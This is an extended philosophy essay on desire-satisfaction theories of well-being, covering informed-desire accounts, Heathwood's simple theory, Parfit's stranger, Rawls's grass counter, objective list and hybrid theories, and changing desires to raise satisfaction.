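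In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argues that a person's good is determined by the plan of life she would choose after careful deliberation with all the relevant facts. He starts from her more fundamental desires and uses principles of rational choice to discard inferior plans. One principle favors a plan that achieves everything another plan would and something more. If a traveler can do in Paris all that she wanted to do in Rome, and other things besides, she should go to Paris. Several plans will usually remain. The person then considers, with all the relevant facts before her, what it would be like to carry out each of them, and chooses the one that would best fulfil her fundamental desires. Rawls calls this deliberative rationality. Real people have less information, so someone who deliberates as well as she can may follow a sensible plan and still miss what is actually best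 for her.

Peter Railton turned the informed self into an advisor. As Shemmer (2011) formulates Railton's view in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveler with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew all about his body and circumstances and made no errors of reasoning, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

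Railton had a good reason to ask what the informed self wants for the actual self. A Lonnie who knew everything would not need a map or a doctor, so his desires for himself would be a poor guide to what the real Lonnie needs, but as an advisor he would want the real Lonnie to have the map.

The three proposals treat the monk differently. Brandt would expose the monk to the facts and see whether his present desire to stay survived, and whether new desires appeared. Rawls would have him compare life in the monastery, the kitchen and the garden, and choose among them. Railton would imagine a monk who knew all three lives and ask what he would want for the sheltered monk. The informed monk might prefer the garden for himself and still want the sheltered monk to stay, because he knew how frightening the other would find the outside world.

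Suppose the advisor does favor the garden, and the abbot sends the monk there. If the monk never comes to want anything about his new life, a desire theorist probably cannot say he has benefited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a person must actually have a desire to benefit from its satisfaction. A theory on which the monk benefits anyway would amount to an objective list theory that uses hypothetical desires to discover what is on the list. Requiring an actual desire makes little difference in Sobel's pineapple case, since a man who loves the taste will presumably want it while he is eating it.

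### Heathwood's case for leaving desires as they are

Many philosophers have thought that cases like the polluted river refute any theory based on actual desires. James Griffin called the objection "overwhelming". Heathwood thinks the critics have confused two ways something can be bad for a person. Something is bad in itself if a life that contains it is worse than an otherwise identical life without it. Something is bad overall if, counting all its effects, it makes her life worse than it would otherwise have been.

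Suppose the man at the river is due at his sister's wedding the next day, and that his basic desires have these strengths:

| What he wants for its own sake | Strength | He drinks | He stays thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To be rid of his thirst this hour | 6 | +6 | −6 |
| Not to feel sick tomorrow | 10 | −10 | +10 |
| To dance at the wedding | 7 | −7 | +7 |
| Total | | −11 | +11 |

On the simple theory, as on the critics' view, drinking is bad for him overall. The critics may still object that the theory gives him 6 points for satisfying a foolish desire. Heathwood answers by comparing two versions of the first few minutes, before the drink could make him ill. In one the man has had his drink, and in the other he is parched and longs for water. He is plainly better off in the first. So quenching his thirst was good for him in itself, and drinking was bad overall because it later made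 him sick.

A drink that killed him painlessly would cause no later frustration, but it would deprive him of the rest of his life. If the rest of his life would have come to +200, he would have given that up for a few minutes without thirst. This calculation does not use the desires of a better-informed man.

The same reasoning applies to people who have all the facts. Heathwood describes a man who knows he needs to see the dentist but wants to avoid the drill. If he were going to die just after the appointment time regardless, he would be better off skipping it and doing something he really wanted to do. His desire to stay away is bad for him only because skipping the appointment will leave him with a toothache.

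Heathwood also requires concurrence, meaning that getting something satisfies a desire only if the person still wants it while she has it. This helps with the woman who marries her sweetheart. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, compared some disappointing successes to Dead Sea apples, fruit that turns to ashes in the mouth. He thought a theory could deal with them by counting only the desires of people who knew what they were getting. Heathwood can deal with them without requiring that knowledge. If the woman stops wanting to be married after a year, the marriage satisfies that desire for a year at most, and the quarrels frustrate other desires she has. Heathwood treats many desires that advertisers arouse the same way.

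The simple theory can also handle the monk's case, because it counts the desires he would have in each life, as it did for Ines. If he would come to love gardening and do it for years, his life outside may have the larger total, even though he cannot want it yet.

Heathwood's sums yield a less comfortable result when the person never discovers the mistake. Suppose a man wants to harm Joe because he wrongly believes that Joe cheated him. He succeeds and never learns the truth, so nothing later frustrates him. The simple theory seems to have to count his revenge as a full benefit to him, even though it was based on an error.

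*Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010), a blog post, responds to this problem by arguing that such desires are ordinarily conditional. The man wants to harm Joe if Joe cheated him, and since Joe did not, harming him doesn't satisfy the desire. The man might instead want to harm Joe whether or not Joe cheated him, but happen to be someone who would lose the desire if he learned more. In that case, the post argues, his ignorance is no reason to discount what he wants. It compares him to someone with an implant that would make him want to eat grass if he learned plant biology. That person's ordinary diet depends on his ignorance, but this has no bearing on what he should eat.

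The implant is a serious problem for Brandt, whose test considers only what information would cause a person to want. We can know that a desire would disappear under cognitive psychotherapy without knowing whether the facts counted against it or merely triggered its loss, as plant biology triggers the implant. The proposal about conditions is also difficult to apply, because people rarely spell out the conditions on their desires, even to themselves. A man who has hated Joe for twenty years may still want to harm him after the accusation is discredited, and it may be unclear whether he wanted this unconditionally all along or has just acquired a new desire.

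Heathwood himself thinks the simple theory is probably false because of desires about things remote from a person's life. He does not think that mistaken desires refute it.

### Whether anyone could compare the lives

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the appeal to full information is unworkable. *Against Utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument as a series of choices about how the informed self is supposed to learn what each possible life is like.

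If the informed self only studies descriptions of the lives, it may not learn everything it would learn by living them. The monk could read a great deal about falling in love and still not know what he was missing.

Perhaps the informed self has to live each life. But if he lives one after another and remembers them all, he can never find out what the monk's life is like for the monk, who has known nothing else, because remembering forty years of marriage and city life would make the monastery a very different experience.

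He might instead forget each life before he begins the next, and recover all his memories at the end. But he may then remember conflicting verdicts. As a monk he thought gardeners wasted their lives on worldly things, and as a gardener he thought the monastery was a prison. He needs some way of deciding which verdict to trust, and having all the memories does not give him one.

Rosati (1995) raised a similar difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains it by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavor. Someone can compare licorice with peach because her tastes will be the same whichever she eats. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. A normal person would already have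 to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so chameleon-like that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Others think the task is easier than it looks. *Against Utilitarianism* reports that Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, denied that a judge must adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. Tupa doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense.

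Gwern replies that Sobel requires the informed self never to make a mistake, and that no moral theory could meet this standard. He adds that the argument may matter for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. A commenter on his post points out that some lives are easy to compare without living them. If Alice spends her only day of life reading a good book while angry baboons beat Bob up, Alice has the better life.

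Another commenter suggests that where some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, neither life is better for her. Perhaps a theory of well-being does not have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness does not have to classify every head. This is a reasonable reply to Sobel, but it makes the theory much less useful. Nobody needed a theory to choose between the book and the baboons. Philosophers wanted full information for choices like the monk's, and his informed selves might disagree about that one.

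A theory that requires less information may be better. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full" means everything there is to know about a person's options, and that she might accept a theory that required only as much as the person can know. For the monk, this could mean asking what he would want after working in the garden for a few months. His answer would be useful evidence, though it might change after a few more months.

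### Whether the actual person has reason to listen

Even if an ideal advisor is possible, it isn't obvious why anyone should care what the advisor wants. Loeb explains that tying a person's good to her motivations is appealing partly because, if her good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it. Rosati argues that full-information theories can have the same fault.

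In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Her advisor can understand the discomfort this causes only by feeling empathy for the friends. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care that the advisor wants her to be kinder. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order the chocolate pie.

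Railton's theory avoids the problem in the pie example. The advisor knows that his actual self hates chocolate, and is asked only what he wants that self to want, so he can tell him to order something else. The empathy example is harder to deal with, because empathy may affect what the advisor wants for the woman as well as what she would want in her place. Sobel even suggested that an informed self might find the actual one so pathetic that it wished her dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, but that seems too quick, because the advisor is supposed to be a version of the person and not a machine. Railton could require the advisor to care about the actual self, but he would then need to explain what caring about someone involves without relying on a prior idea of what is good for her.

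In 1988 J. David Velleman raised another problem for Brandt. The same facts can be represented vividly in more than one way, and the differences may affect what people want. A smoker might learn about lung cancer from a table of death rates, from photographs of tumors or from a week on a hospital ward. Even if all three taught him the same facts, he might quit after one and not after another. There may therefore be no single answer to the question of what he would want if he were vividly informed.

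In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the informed self against a related argument of Rosati's. Rosati says that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. For example, a short-tempered man may want to become patient. Beaulieu answers that this ideal is itself one of his motivations, so an informed version of him would take it into account. Her answer works for the man because he already has the ideal, but it does not help the woman without empathy, who has no wish to become kinder.

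Shemmer draws a limit from Railton's own formula. The informed self, as advisor, can't want the actual person to want something that it would be irrational for him to want, and there must be a particular way he could rationally acquire the desire. The advisor can therefore reasonably want him to have a desire only if she could reliably convey to him what would lead him to it. If nobody could convey to the monk what is good about gardening, his advisor could not reasonably want him to long for it, however happy it would make him. This limit ties the advice more closely to the actual person, but it makes the theory less useful for someone who cannot picture the alternative.

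### Whether idealizing assumes the answer

David Enoch argued in 2005 that desire theorists have no good reason to correct people's desires. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If whatever the watch showed became the right time, there would be nothing to correct. Likewise, Enoch thinks, correcting desires makes sense if desires help us detect what is already good for us. Desire theorists say that desires make things good for us, so they seem to lose this reason for correcting desires.

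A desire theorist could say that informed desires give more plausible answers about particular cases, such as the sweetheart. Enoch replies that a theory needs some rationale besides giving the right answers, since one could in principle construct many theories that gave them. He thinks she faces a dilemma: actual desires give the wrong answers, and the natural reason for preferring informed ones depends on the assumption that desires do not settle what is good.

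Sobel attacked full information in 1994 but defended idealizing in 2009. He asks how we would find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. We might clean her palate between tastes, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste did not spoil one of the flavors. We would take these precautions even though her favorite depends entirely on what she likes, and we could take them without aiming at a particular result. They make sure that she is reacting to the ice cream, just as information makes sure that a person's desire is a response to what an option would really be like.

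Sobel adds that full information would be a strange choice for someone trying to rig the theory to give particular answers, since critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want.

Despite Enoch's argument, desire theorists may still have a reason to correct desires, because the woman's desire for the marriage is a response to a marriage she will not get. But Sobel's reply does not justify every kind of correction. A student might want to be a musician when she is excited after a concert and an accountant when she is calm, while knowing all the relevant facts about both careers each time. A theorist who counts only her calm desires needs a reason other than "she wants it as it really is", which is equally true of both desires.

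The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that different ways of informing and improving a person may produce different selves, and that she has to choose among these methods with the values she has now. He concludes that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and often have to create themselves now. If he is right, the student cannot settle her question just by learning more about what her ideal self would want, because she also has to decide which ideal to follow.

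### What information leaves alone

By the end of the 1990s, most defenders of desire theories counted only the desires that people would have with better information. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) argued that philosophers' reasons for idealizing desires were inadequate, and that the best response to Sobel and Rosati is to return to actual desires. Heathwood's treatment of the polluted river supports him, and the same approach can handle the marriage and the monk. A theorist who counts only basic desires, requires that people still want a thing when they get it, and adds up the consequences will get most of the answers that made informed desires attractive.

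Information remains useful for deciding what to do. The man at the river needs to know about the pollution whether or not that knowledge affects how his good is defined. But some desires would stay the same however much information a person had. For example, the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays already knows exactly how much the operation will hurt.

Heathwood discusses a man who feels guilty about past crimes and punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job. It makes him miserable, as he knew it would. Heathwood says the man's desire to be badly off is satisfied, and that this is good for him in itself. But being bored means wanting to do something else, so his days are full of frustrated desires. These must outweigh the one satisfied desire, because otherwise he would not be badly off.

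The sums can lead to a contradiction if he wants his punishment strongly enough. Suppose that at some moment he has two frustrated desires of strength 3, and also wants, with strength 10, his well-being at that moment to be below zero. If it is below zero, this last desire is satisfied, and his total is 10 − 6 = 4. If it isn't, the desire is frustrated, and his total is −10 − 6 = −16. Either way the result contradicts the assumption. Heathwood replies that desires can produce such paradoxes without any theory of well-being. If a man's only desire were that none of his desires be satisfied, it would be satisfied if and only if it was not. Heathwood leaves the solution open, though he suggests that such desires may be impossible.

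The self-punisher's desire makes him miserable, but someone else could know all the facts, want something that seems worthless, and enjoy it for the rest of their life. Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who wants only to count blades of grass. A critic who thinks the mathematician gains nothing from counting cannot blame ignorance or later frustration, and has to find some other fault with the desire.

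## Satisfied desires that seem to add nothing to a life

A person who knows every relevant fact can still want something that seems to have nothing to do with her own life, such as a stranger's recovery from an illness. She can also want something that concerns her own life but hardly seems worth having. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) gives the example of wanting to have exactly 92 friends. The two problems need different answers, because the stranger's recovery does have value and the number of friends a woman has is part of her life.

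### The stranger on the train

In 1984 Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit sympathizes and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit learning of it. On the simple desire theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, and the more he wanted it, the better his life goes. Parfit found that implausible and concluded that we should reject any theory that counts every desire.

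Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, mentions similar cases, such as wanting people in the 29th century to flourish, wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and wanting Napoleon's favorite color to have been blue. On the simple theory, each of these desires makes the person's life better if it is satisfied and worse if it is not, even though the person will never find out whether it was satisfied.

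Counting every desire also makes self-sacrifice hard to describe. Suppose a woman wants above all to save some strangers from a fire, and she saves them and survives, but with terrible burns. If her desire to save them had a strength of 50 and the burns frustrate other desires with a total strength of 30, the theory implies that she is better off overall. But most people would say she gave up part of her own good for others.

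Philosophers who want to keep the desire theory usually respond by restricting which satisfied desires count. In *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, Heathwood (2014) describes an uncle who goes into exile and whom he will never hear from again. He hopes his uncle is happy and healthy, and the uncle is both. Heathwood thinks this does him no good, because a person benefits only if she is aware that what she wanted has happened. Another popular restriction admits only desires about a person's own life. Mark Overvold made this more precise in 1980 by counting only desires for things that logically could not happen unless the person existed at the time. Barrett proposes counting only what a person wants for her own sake.

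| Satisfied desires that count | The stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it | Ines sees her football club win promotion | A woman does her duty at ruinous cost to herself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All basic desires | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those she knows to be satisfied | No | Yes | Yes |
| Those about her own life, as Overvold defines them | No | No | Yes |
| Those she has for her own sake | No | Perhaps | Usually not |

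Heathwood rejects the own-life restriction because he thinks football fans do benefit when their team wins. The restriction also doesn't help with sacrifice. A woman cannot do her duty unless she exists, so on Overvold's test doing it counts as a benefit to her, however much she loses by it.

Lack of awareness does not seem to be the main explanation either. Barrett imagines someone who still wants the stranger to recover many years later and then learns that he has. He thinks that satisfying her desire still doesn't seem to make her better off. This verdict is less certain than the original one, because the news would presumably please her, and it is hard to set that pleasure aside.

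The awareness condition also has awkward results for harms. Lukas retells a story by the philosopher Joel Feinberg about Judy, who spends thirty years building up an institution. A month before she dies, it collapses and leaves her in disgrace, but her friends hide this from her. Many people think the collapse was bad for Judy. A theorist could allow for this by requiring awareness only for benefits. But then, if the stranger on the train had died, his death would have harmed Parfit even though Parfit never heard of it.

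### Wanting something for one's own sake

Philosophers usually describe a desire by saying who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett thinks this leaves out for whose sake the person has it. A daughter might accuse her father of wanting her to win a prize for his sake rather than hers. Whichever it is, the same man wants the same thing, and he may want it equally strongly, so those three features don't capture the difference.

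Barrett argues that the distinction between means and ends doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the selfish father wants the prize only as a means to feeling successful as a parent. But the difference also appears among desires that aren't means to anything. When a friend's child is in danger, you can want the child to be safe as an end in itself, and want this for the child's sake, for the parent's sake, or for nobody's sake in particular.

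Barrett then revises the desire theory so that something is good for a person to the extent that she has a basic desire for it for her own sake. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery isn't good for Parfit. The woman at the fire acted for the sake of the people inside, so she could do what she most wanted and still end up worse off. Parents often want their children's lives to go well for the parents' own sake as well as the children's, so a child's doing well can also be good for the parent. Barrett imagines a parent who tells a child to wear a helmet "for me".

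Someone could, for her own sake, want a stranger she met on a train to recover. If she felt a real bond with him, it seems natural that his recovery would be good for her, much as a friend's would. If she felt no bond and just has this peculiar desire, Barrett says the problem is that the desire looks pointless, and a desire theorist can treat it like other pointless desires.

Critics may also suspect that the proposal is circular. If wanting something for my own sake just means wanting it because it is good for me, the theory uses the idea of what is good for me to explain what is good for me. Barrett replies that we can want something for a person's sake while thinking it will make her worse off. A mother may admit that her debauched son is living very well and still want him, for his sake, to become a decent man. This is a fair reply, though a critic could insist that the mother must think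 decency would be good for her son in some way, even if he had much less fun.

A bigger difficulty is that it is often unclear for whose sake someone wants something. Ines wants her football club to win promotion, but she might be unable to tell whether she wants it for her own sake, the club's or the town's. On Barrett's theory, whether the promotion benefits her depends on the answer. Babies raise a similar problem. A baby wants milk and benefits from getting it, but it probably lacks the concept of itself that wanting things for its own sake would seem to require. Barrett would have to say that a baby's desires are for its own sake in some simpler way.

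Lukas would rather drop the restrictions and accept that Parfit benefits. Strictly speaking, on Lukas's view, the benefit comes from the combination of wanting the recovery and getting it, not from the recovery alone. Lukas also thinks the theory's breadth is its main advantage over hedonism. Because the theory counts desires about things Judy never learns of, it can explain why her life went worse when her institution collapsed, even though her experiences stayed the same.

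But a desire theorist can treat Judy's case differently from that of Parfit's stranger. Feinberg says that Judy worked both for the good of society and for her own glory, so she wanted the institution to last partly for her own sake. Barrett's theory can therefore count its collapse as bad for her without counting the stranger's cure as good for the person who wanted it.

### Blades of grass and a duck

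None of these restrictions obviously excludes the man who wants to count blades of grass. He knows when he is counting, the counting is part of his own life, and he may well want it for his own sake. The philosopher W.T. Stace used the example in 1944, but Rawls's version is more famous. In it, the man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee and spends the rest of his time counting the grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Critics of the desire theory use the example to argue that a person can get something he wants and fully understands without benefiting from it.

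Richard Kraut, another critic, thinks the desire theory is "too accepting of desires as they stand". In 1994 he described a man whose project is to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. He also describes a boy who wants to throw a rock at a duck. The boy is in some ways a better example than the man with the grass, because he need not be strange. Most people remember impulses like his from childhood. If hitting the duck would do him no good at all, then the theory has trouble with ordinary desires as well as eccentric ones.

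Other desires are much worse than pointless. Heathwood discusses Ted Bundy, the American serial killer, who wanted above all to have power over strangers and make them suffer, and for years got what he wanted. A desire theorist apparently has to say that those years went well for Bundy. Heathwood accepts this and thinks it helps explain why the case is so sickening, since Bundy was doing unspeakable things and living well because of them.

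Some defenders reply that critics read something bad into these cases. Most of us would find it tedious and lonely to count grass all day, so we may picture the man as bored or unhappy without noticing. Rawls himself said that on meeting such a man we would look for other explanations. Perhaps he was neurotic and counted grass to avoid human company, which he had come to dread. If so, his way of life frustrates other desires he has, and he can be badly off even on the simple theory.

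Rawls did not think this had to be the explanation, though. He accepted that if the man's nature really is to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, and nobody can change him, a good life for him would center on counting grass. Many desire theorists agree. They can ask us to compare a day he spends counting grass on a sunny lawn with a day he spends locked in a room overlooking it. He is surely better off on the lawn. A hedonist will say that this is only because he enjoys himself there. That may be right, but a critic who agrees can no longer claim that the counting does nothing for him.

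The critic could make the more modest claim that the man would be better off if he wanted to do something more worthwhile, such as mathematics, and did it. If his desires in the two lives were equally strong and equally well satisfied, the simple theory implies that he would be no better off. Comparing his two days doesn't help settle this, because he wants to count grass on both of them. Someone could agree that he benefits from counting and still think that a satisfied desire adds more to his life the more fitting the desire is.

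Kraut's example of the boy who wants to hit a duck is easier for the simple theory to handle than it looks. The boy's desire is probably weak and lasts a minute, so on the simple theory he gains only a point or two of welfare by hitting the duck, and he may lose more than that if he feels sorry afterwards. Kraut can reply that even one point is too many. But we can't easily be confident about such a small amount, especially since the cruelty to the duck may affect our judgment of what the boy gains.

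### Saying what is attractive about it

Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, tries to explain when satisfying a strange desire benefits a person. He adapts Anscombe's demand that a man who wants a saucer of mud say what is desirable about it. Bruckner proposes that satisfying a desire adds to a person's well-being if and only if she could, if asked, describe what she wants in a way that lets others see what attracts her to it.

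Bruckner's main example is a woman who wants to sit on her deck and watch the sunset. If she says that the colors are gorgeous, we can see what she gets out of it. If she can say only that her family always did it and that it has become a habit, she has explained where the desire came from but not what is good about watching the sunset. Bruckner says that if she can never do better than this, watching the sunset is like always tying the left shoe before the right, and does her no good. Her listeners don't have to share her taste to understand her reason, just as a clumsy man who hates engines can understand why somebody else enjoys repairing them.

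The grass counter could easily pass this test. He might say he likes finding an exact number nobody has ever known, or that the repetition calms him. So Bruckner concludes that such people do benefit. His condition also explains why they seem not to when we first hear about them, since philosophers usually introduce the grass counter without telling us what he likes about counting grass. Kraut's boy would probably pass too, if he said he wanted to see whether he could hit something that far away.

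Lin objected in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* (2016) that the description doesn't help explain why satisfying the desire is good for someone. On Lin's view, the sunset is good for the woman because it attracts her, which is more than being disposed to go out and look at it. Her ability to tell other people what attracts her seems irrelevant. Lin also thinks that the two accounts pick out the same desires. A defender of Bruckner can answer that they do so because wanting something partly consists in seeing it in some favorable light that one could describe.

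Lin seems to have the better explanation. A dog that wants to chase a ball benefits from chasing it, and a baby that wants its mother benefits from being with her, though neither can describe the attraction. Even among adults, the ability to describe an attraction depends partly on verbal skill. Neither explanation would satisfy Kraut, though, because he can understand what a man likes about knocking down icicles and still think it a waste of the man's time.

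### Whether wanting comes first

Some critics think that the trouble with the desire theory goes deeper than odd cases, because it puts things in the wrong order. Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that we desire things because they seem good to us, rather than the other way round. If so, there is a simple argument against the theory:

1. When a person wants something for its own sake, she wants it because it seems good to her.
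2. If she is right about it, the thing was already good before she wanted it.
3. So her wanting it cannot be what makes it good.

As Heathwood notes, Spinoza held the opposite view, that we call a thing good because we desire it. A desire theorist could agree with Spinoza and reject the first premise. That is plausible for thirst, since a thirsty person can want water without first having an opinion about it, but less plausible for someone who takes up prison reform after reading about it for a year.

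A more promising answer is to ask what "good" means in the premises. The woman on the deck wants to watch the sunset because of its colors. Parfit wants the stranger to get well because it will be good for the stranger. Neither wants the thing because it will be good for them, so neither case shows that it was good for them before they wanted it. The desire theorist can accept that people want things because of what the things are like, and add that colors do a person good only if they appeal to her. Similarly, we laugh at a joke because it is funny, but it doesn't follow that a joke would be funny if nobody could be amused.

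Sometimes people do want a thing because they think it will be good for them. A man who has no interest in the cello yet may take it up for that reason. On the desire theory, his belief can still be true as a prediction that he will come to care about playing. But he might also think that music would enrich his life even if he never came to care about it, which a desire theorist has to say is false. The argument about order therefore doesn't refute the desire theory on its own, because anyone who uses it that way is assuming that such thoughts can be true.

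### What objective list theorists say instead

Objective list theorists think that certain things benefit a person whatever her attitude to them. This gives them an easy explanation of the cases that trouble desire theorists. When the stranger whom Parfit wants to recover gets well, the stranger's health improves, not Parfit's. Counting blades of grass brings no friends and little worth knowing, so it adds little or nothing to a life.

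Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends such a theory and treats desires only as evidence of what is good for people. If people badly wanted something but were regularly disappointed when they got it, Reichlin would conclude that their desires had been misleading evidence.

Philosophers often object that objective list theories make a person's good alienating, because something could count as good for her even if she doesn't care about it at all. Heathwood tells a story about Charlie, who reads in a philosophy journal that freedom is one of the things that make a life go better. Charlie moves to a state with higher speed limits, after making sure that he would lose nothing by moving. He never wants to drive faster and never does. Charlie decides that he is no better off, and Heathwood agrees. Heathwood thinks one could tell a similar story about anything on the list.

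Charlie's case is persuasive partly because his new freedom is so trivial. An objectivist could say that freedom matters when it gives people worthwhile things to do, and that driving faster isn't one of them. Reichlin gives weightier examples. People who have always been healthy or politically free may hardly notice it, and often realize how much it meant to them only when they lose it. Shy people who thought they didn't need friends are sometimes persuaded to try making some, and find that their lives are better for it.

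These examples show that people can benefit from things they don't currently want or notice. But the shy man comes to value his friends, and a sick woman misses her health, so both eventually care about the good in question. Heathwood's challenge concerns someone who never would. Suppose that a woman has many devoted friends, tries sincerely to care about them for years, and never feels anything. It is hard to believe that their friendship is good for her in itself, though it may be useful to her. Objectivists sometimes point out that we call things good for people "whether they like it or not". Lauinger's *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* answers that we usually say this about medicine or hard training, which are good as means to something the person does want.

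### Elitism and the unexplained list

A list of goods can also look like a list of what philosophers enjoy. Heathwood mentions people who prefer Muzak to Mozart and mashed potatoes to fine cooking. Telling them they would be better off with better tastes sounds snobbish and may encourage officials to try to improve them against their will.

The worry about officials is easier to answer. Something can be good for a person without anyone having permission to force it on her, and many objective lists include autonomy, the ability to run one's own life, which forcing her would damage. Desire theorists who count only informed desires also overrule what people say they want, so they are poorly placed to object to overruling people as such. The charge of snobbery doesn't show that a list is wrong, since a snobbish claim can be true. But it is a good reason for someone who draws up a list from what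 seems good to him to check whether people who live very differently would agree.

Some objectivists refuse to give a general explanation of why things belong on the list. They say that every explanation stops somewhere, and that a hedonist can't explain why pleasure is good either. But a hedonist accepts only one such claim without explanation, while an objectivist may accept six, and objectivists disagree about whether to include religion, play and virtue.

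Reichlin offers a test. Something belongs on the list if it meets all of these conditions:

- most people want it most of the time;
- most people who get it are glad of it, even if they did not want it before;
- the satisfaction it gives lasts;
- people who have it without noticing its value can come to see that it benefits them;
- people miss it deeply when they lose it.

Friendship passes the test, but revenge fails because its satisfaction soon fades. Reichlin suspects that pleasure fails for the same reason. The result for pleasure counts against the test, because an hour's relief from a migraine seems good for a person even if she has forgotten it by the weekend.

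It is also unclear whether the test explains why things are good or only helps us find them. Reichlin calls desirability the feature that makes the things on the list good, but nearly all his conditions concern how people react to them. Suppose that over a few centuries most people lost interest in knowledge and did not miss it. If Reichlin's conditions determine what is good, knowledge would drop off the list, and what is good for each person would depend on the majority's attitudes. If the conditions are only evidence, knowledge could stay on the list, but we would still not know why it was there. Reichlin says desirability rests on basic features of human nature, which suggests that the conditions are only evidence, but he would then need to say which features matter and why.

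### Requiring both

Hybrid theorists try to avoid alienation by requiring that a person also want or enjoy the good thing. On Lauinger's version, friendship is part of a woman's well-being if and only if she wants it, and the same goes for knowledge, health and the other things on the list. She does not have to want each instance. If she loves music and hears a wonderful song she never knew existed, the song is good for her because she already wanted experiences of that sort.

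Lauinger agrees with Heathwood that Charlie gains nothing from the speed limit, since Charlie has no interest in it. Lauinger also agrees with the objectivist that Bundy gained nothing from having power over his victims, since such power is not worth having. The recovery of the stranger on the train was worthwhile and Parfit wanted it, so a theory that required only these two things would imply that Parfit benefited. Lauinger avoids this by requiring that the event be an instance of health, friendship or some other good in the life of the person who wanted it.

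Objectivists complain that hybrid theories make a person's good depend too much on what she happens to want. If someone doesn't want health, a hybrid theorist has to say that health is no part of her well-being, and objectivists find that incredible. Lauinger calls this the missing-desires objection and credits a version of it to David Brink, who thinks that a life without intellectual or emotional depth is bad for a normal person even if she would choose exactly that life on reflection.

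Lauinger replies that people who don't want these things are extremely rare. Suppose a man takes the subway to see some paintings and flies to the mountains to see the view. Lauinger thinks the best explanation of both trips is that the man has a lasting desire for beauty, though he may seldom be aware of it. Lauinger argues that almost everyone has desires like this for all the basic goods, including many people who appear not to. A recluse may want friends but be afraid that they will hurt him. A severely depressed student who stays in bed may want to accomplish something but feel so terrible, and so sure of failing, that he doesn't try. Someone with anorexia may want to be healthy but have false beliefs about her body and want even more to be thin. In the few cases where the desire really is absent, Lauinger sees no compelling reason to insist that the good would benefit the person anyway.

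The account of depression is convincing, because people who recover often say that they had wanted to do things all along. The recluse is a harder case. Lauinger assumes that everybody has these desires and resolves any doubt in favor of that assumption. If a woman can avoid people for forty years, feel no longing for company and still count as wanting friends, it is not clear what would show that she didn't. Attributing an unfelt desire to her also does little to answer the complaint about alienation, because if she is indifferent to friendship, a desire she never notices doesn't change that.

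Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, adds that hybrid theories also leave unexplained why some things are on the list and others are not. If their defenders answer that all the items are excellent, and that people benefit from wanting and getting excellent things, they have to explain what makes something excellent regardless of what anybody cares about. Raibley prefers to use a person's own attitudes to distinguish the desires whose satisfaction benefits them from those whose satisfaction does not. On the kind of theory he starts from, people benefit by realizing their values through their own activity, and a value is something they care about steadily and regard as part of who they are. Satisfying a passing urge to knock down icicles does not count as a benefit of this kind, and neither does the stranger's recovery, since Parfit did nothing to bring it about. Knocking down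 icicles would count for a man who had devoted his life to it and was proud of doing so.

A hybrid theorist can say that this man's devotion is wasted, but she too must account for the day he spends locked indoors while the icicles melt. If knocking them down is worthless and only worthwhile things can benefit him, keeping him from it seems to deprive him of nothing. She can avoid this result by including pleasure on her list of goods, as Lauinger does, because he then loses the enjoyment he would have had. She would agree with the desire theorist that he is better off outside, and they would disagree only about why and by how much.

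## Raising satisfaction by changing the desires

Someone could unlock the door for the man who sits indoors while his icicles melt, or rid him of his interest in icicles. Arneson (2006), in *Desire Formation and Human Good*, points out that desire satisfaction rises whether the world changes to fit a person's desires or her desires change to fit the world.

Arneson's example is a change in taste from wine to beer, illustrated here with invented numbers. A man's desire for good wine with his dinner has a strength of 6, and his desire to visit his brother on Sundays has a strength of 2. He can afford the wine or the train fare but not both, so he buys the wine and his score is 6 − 2 = 4. A pay rise would bring him to 8. So would replacing his taste for wine with an equally strong taste for beer, because beer is cheap enough to leave him the fare. On the simple desire theory, the two changes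 are equally good for him, but the change in taste would be better if the pay rise meant longer hours that he disliked.

This result is not alarming for ordinary tastes, which people acquire all their lives. Someone who introduces a friend to a dish that the friend comes to love has probably done him a favor. But the same calculation applies to desires that a person would be horrified to lose.

### The bare person

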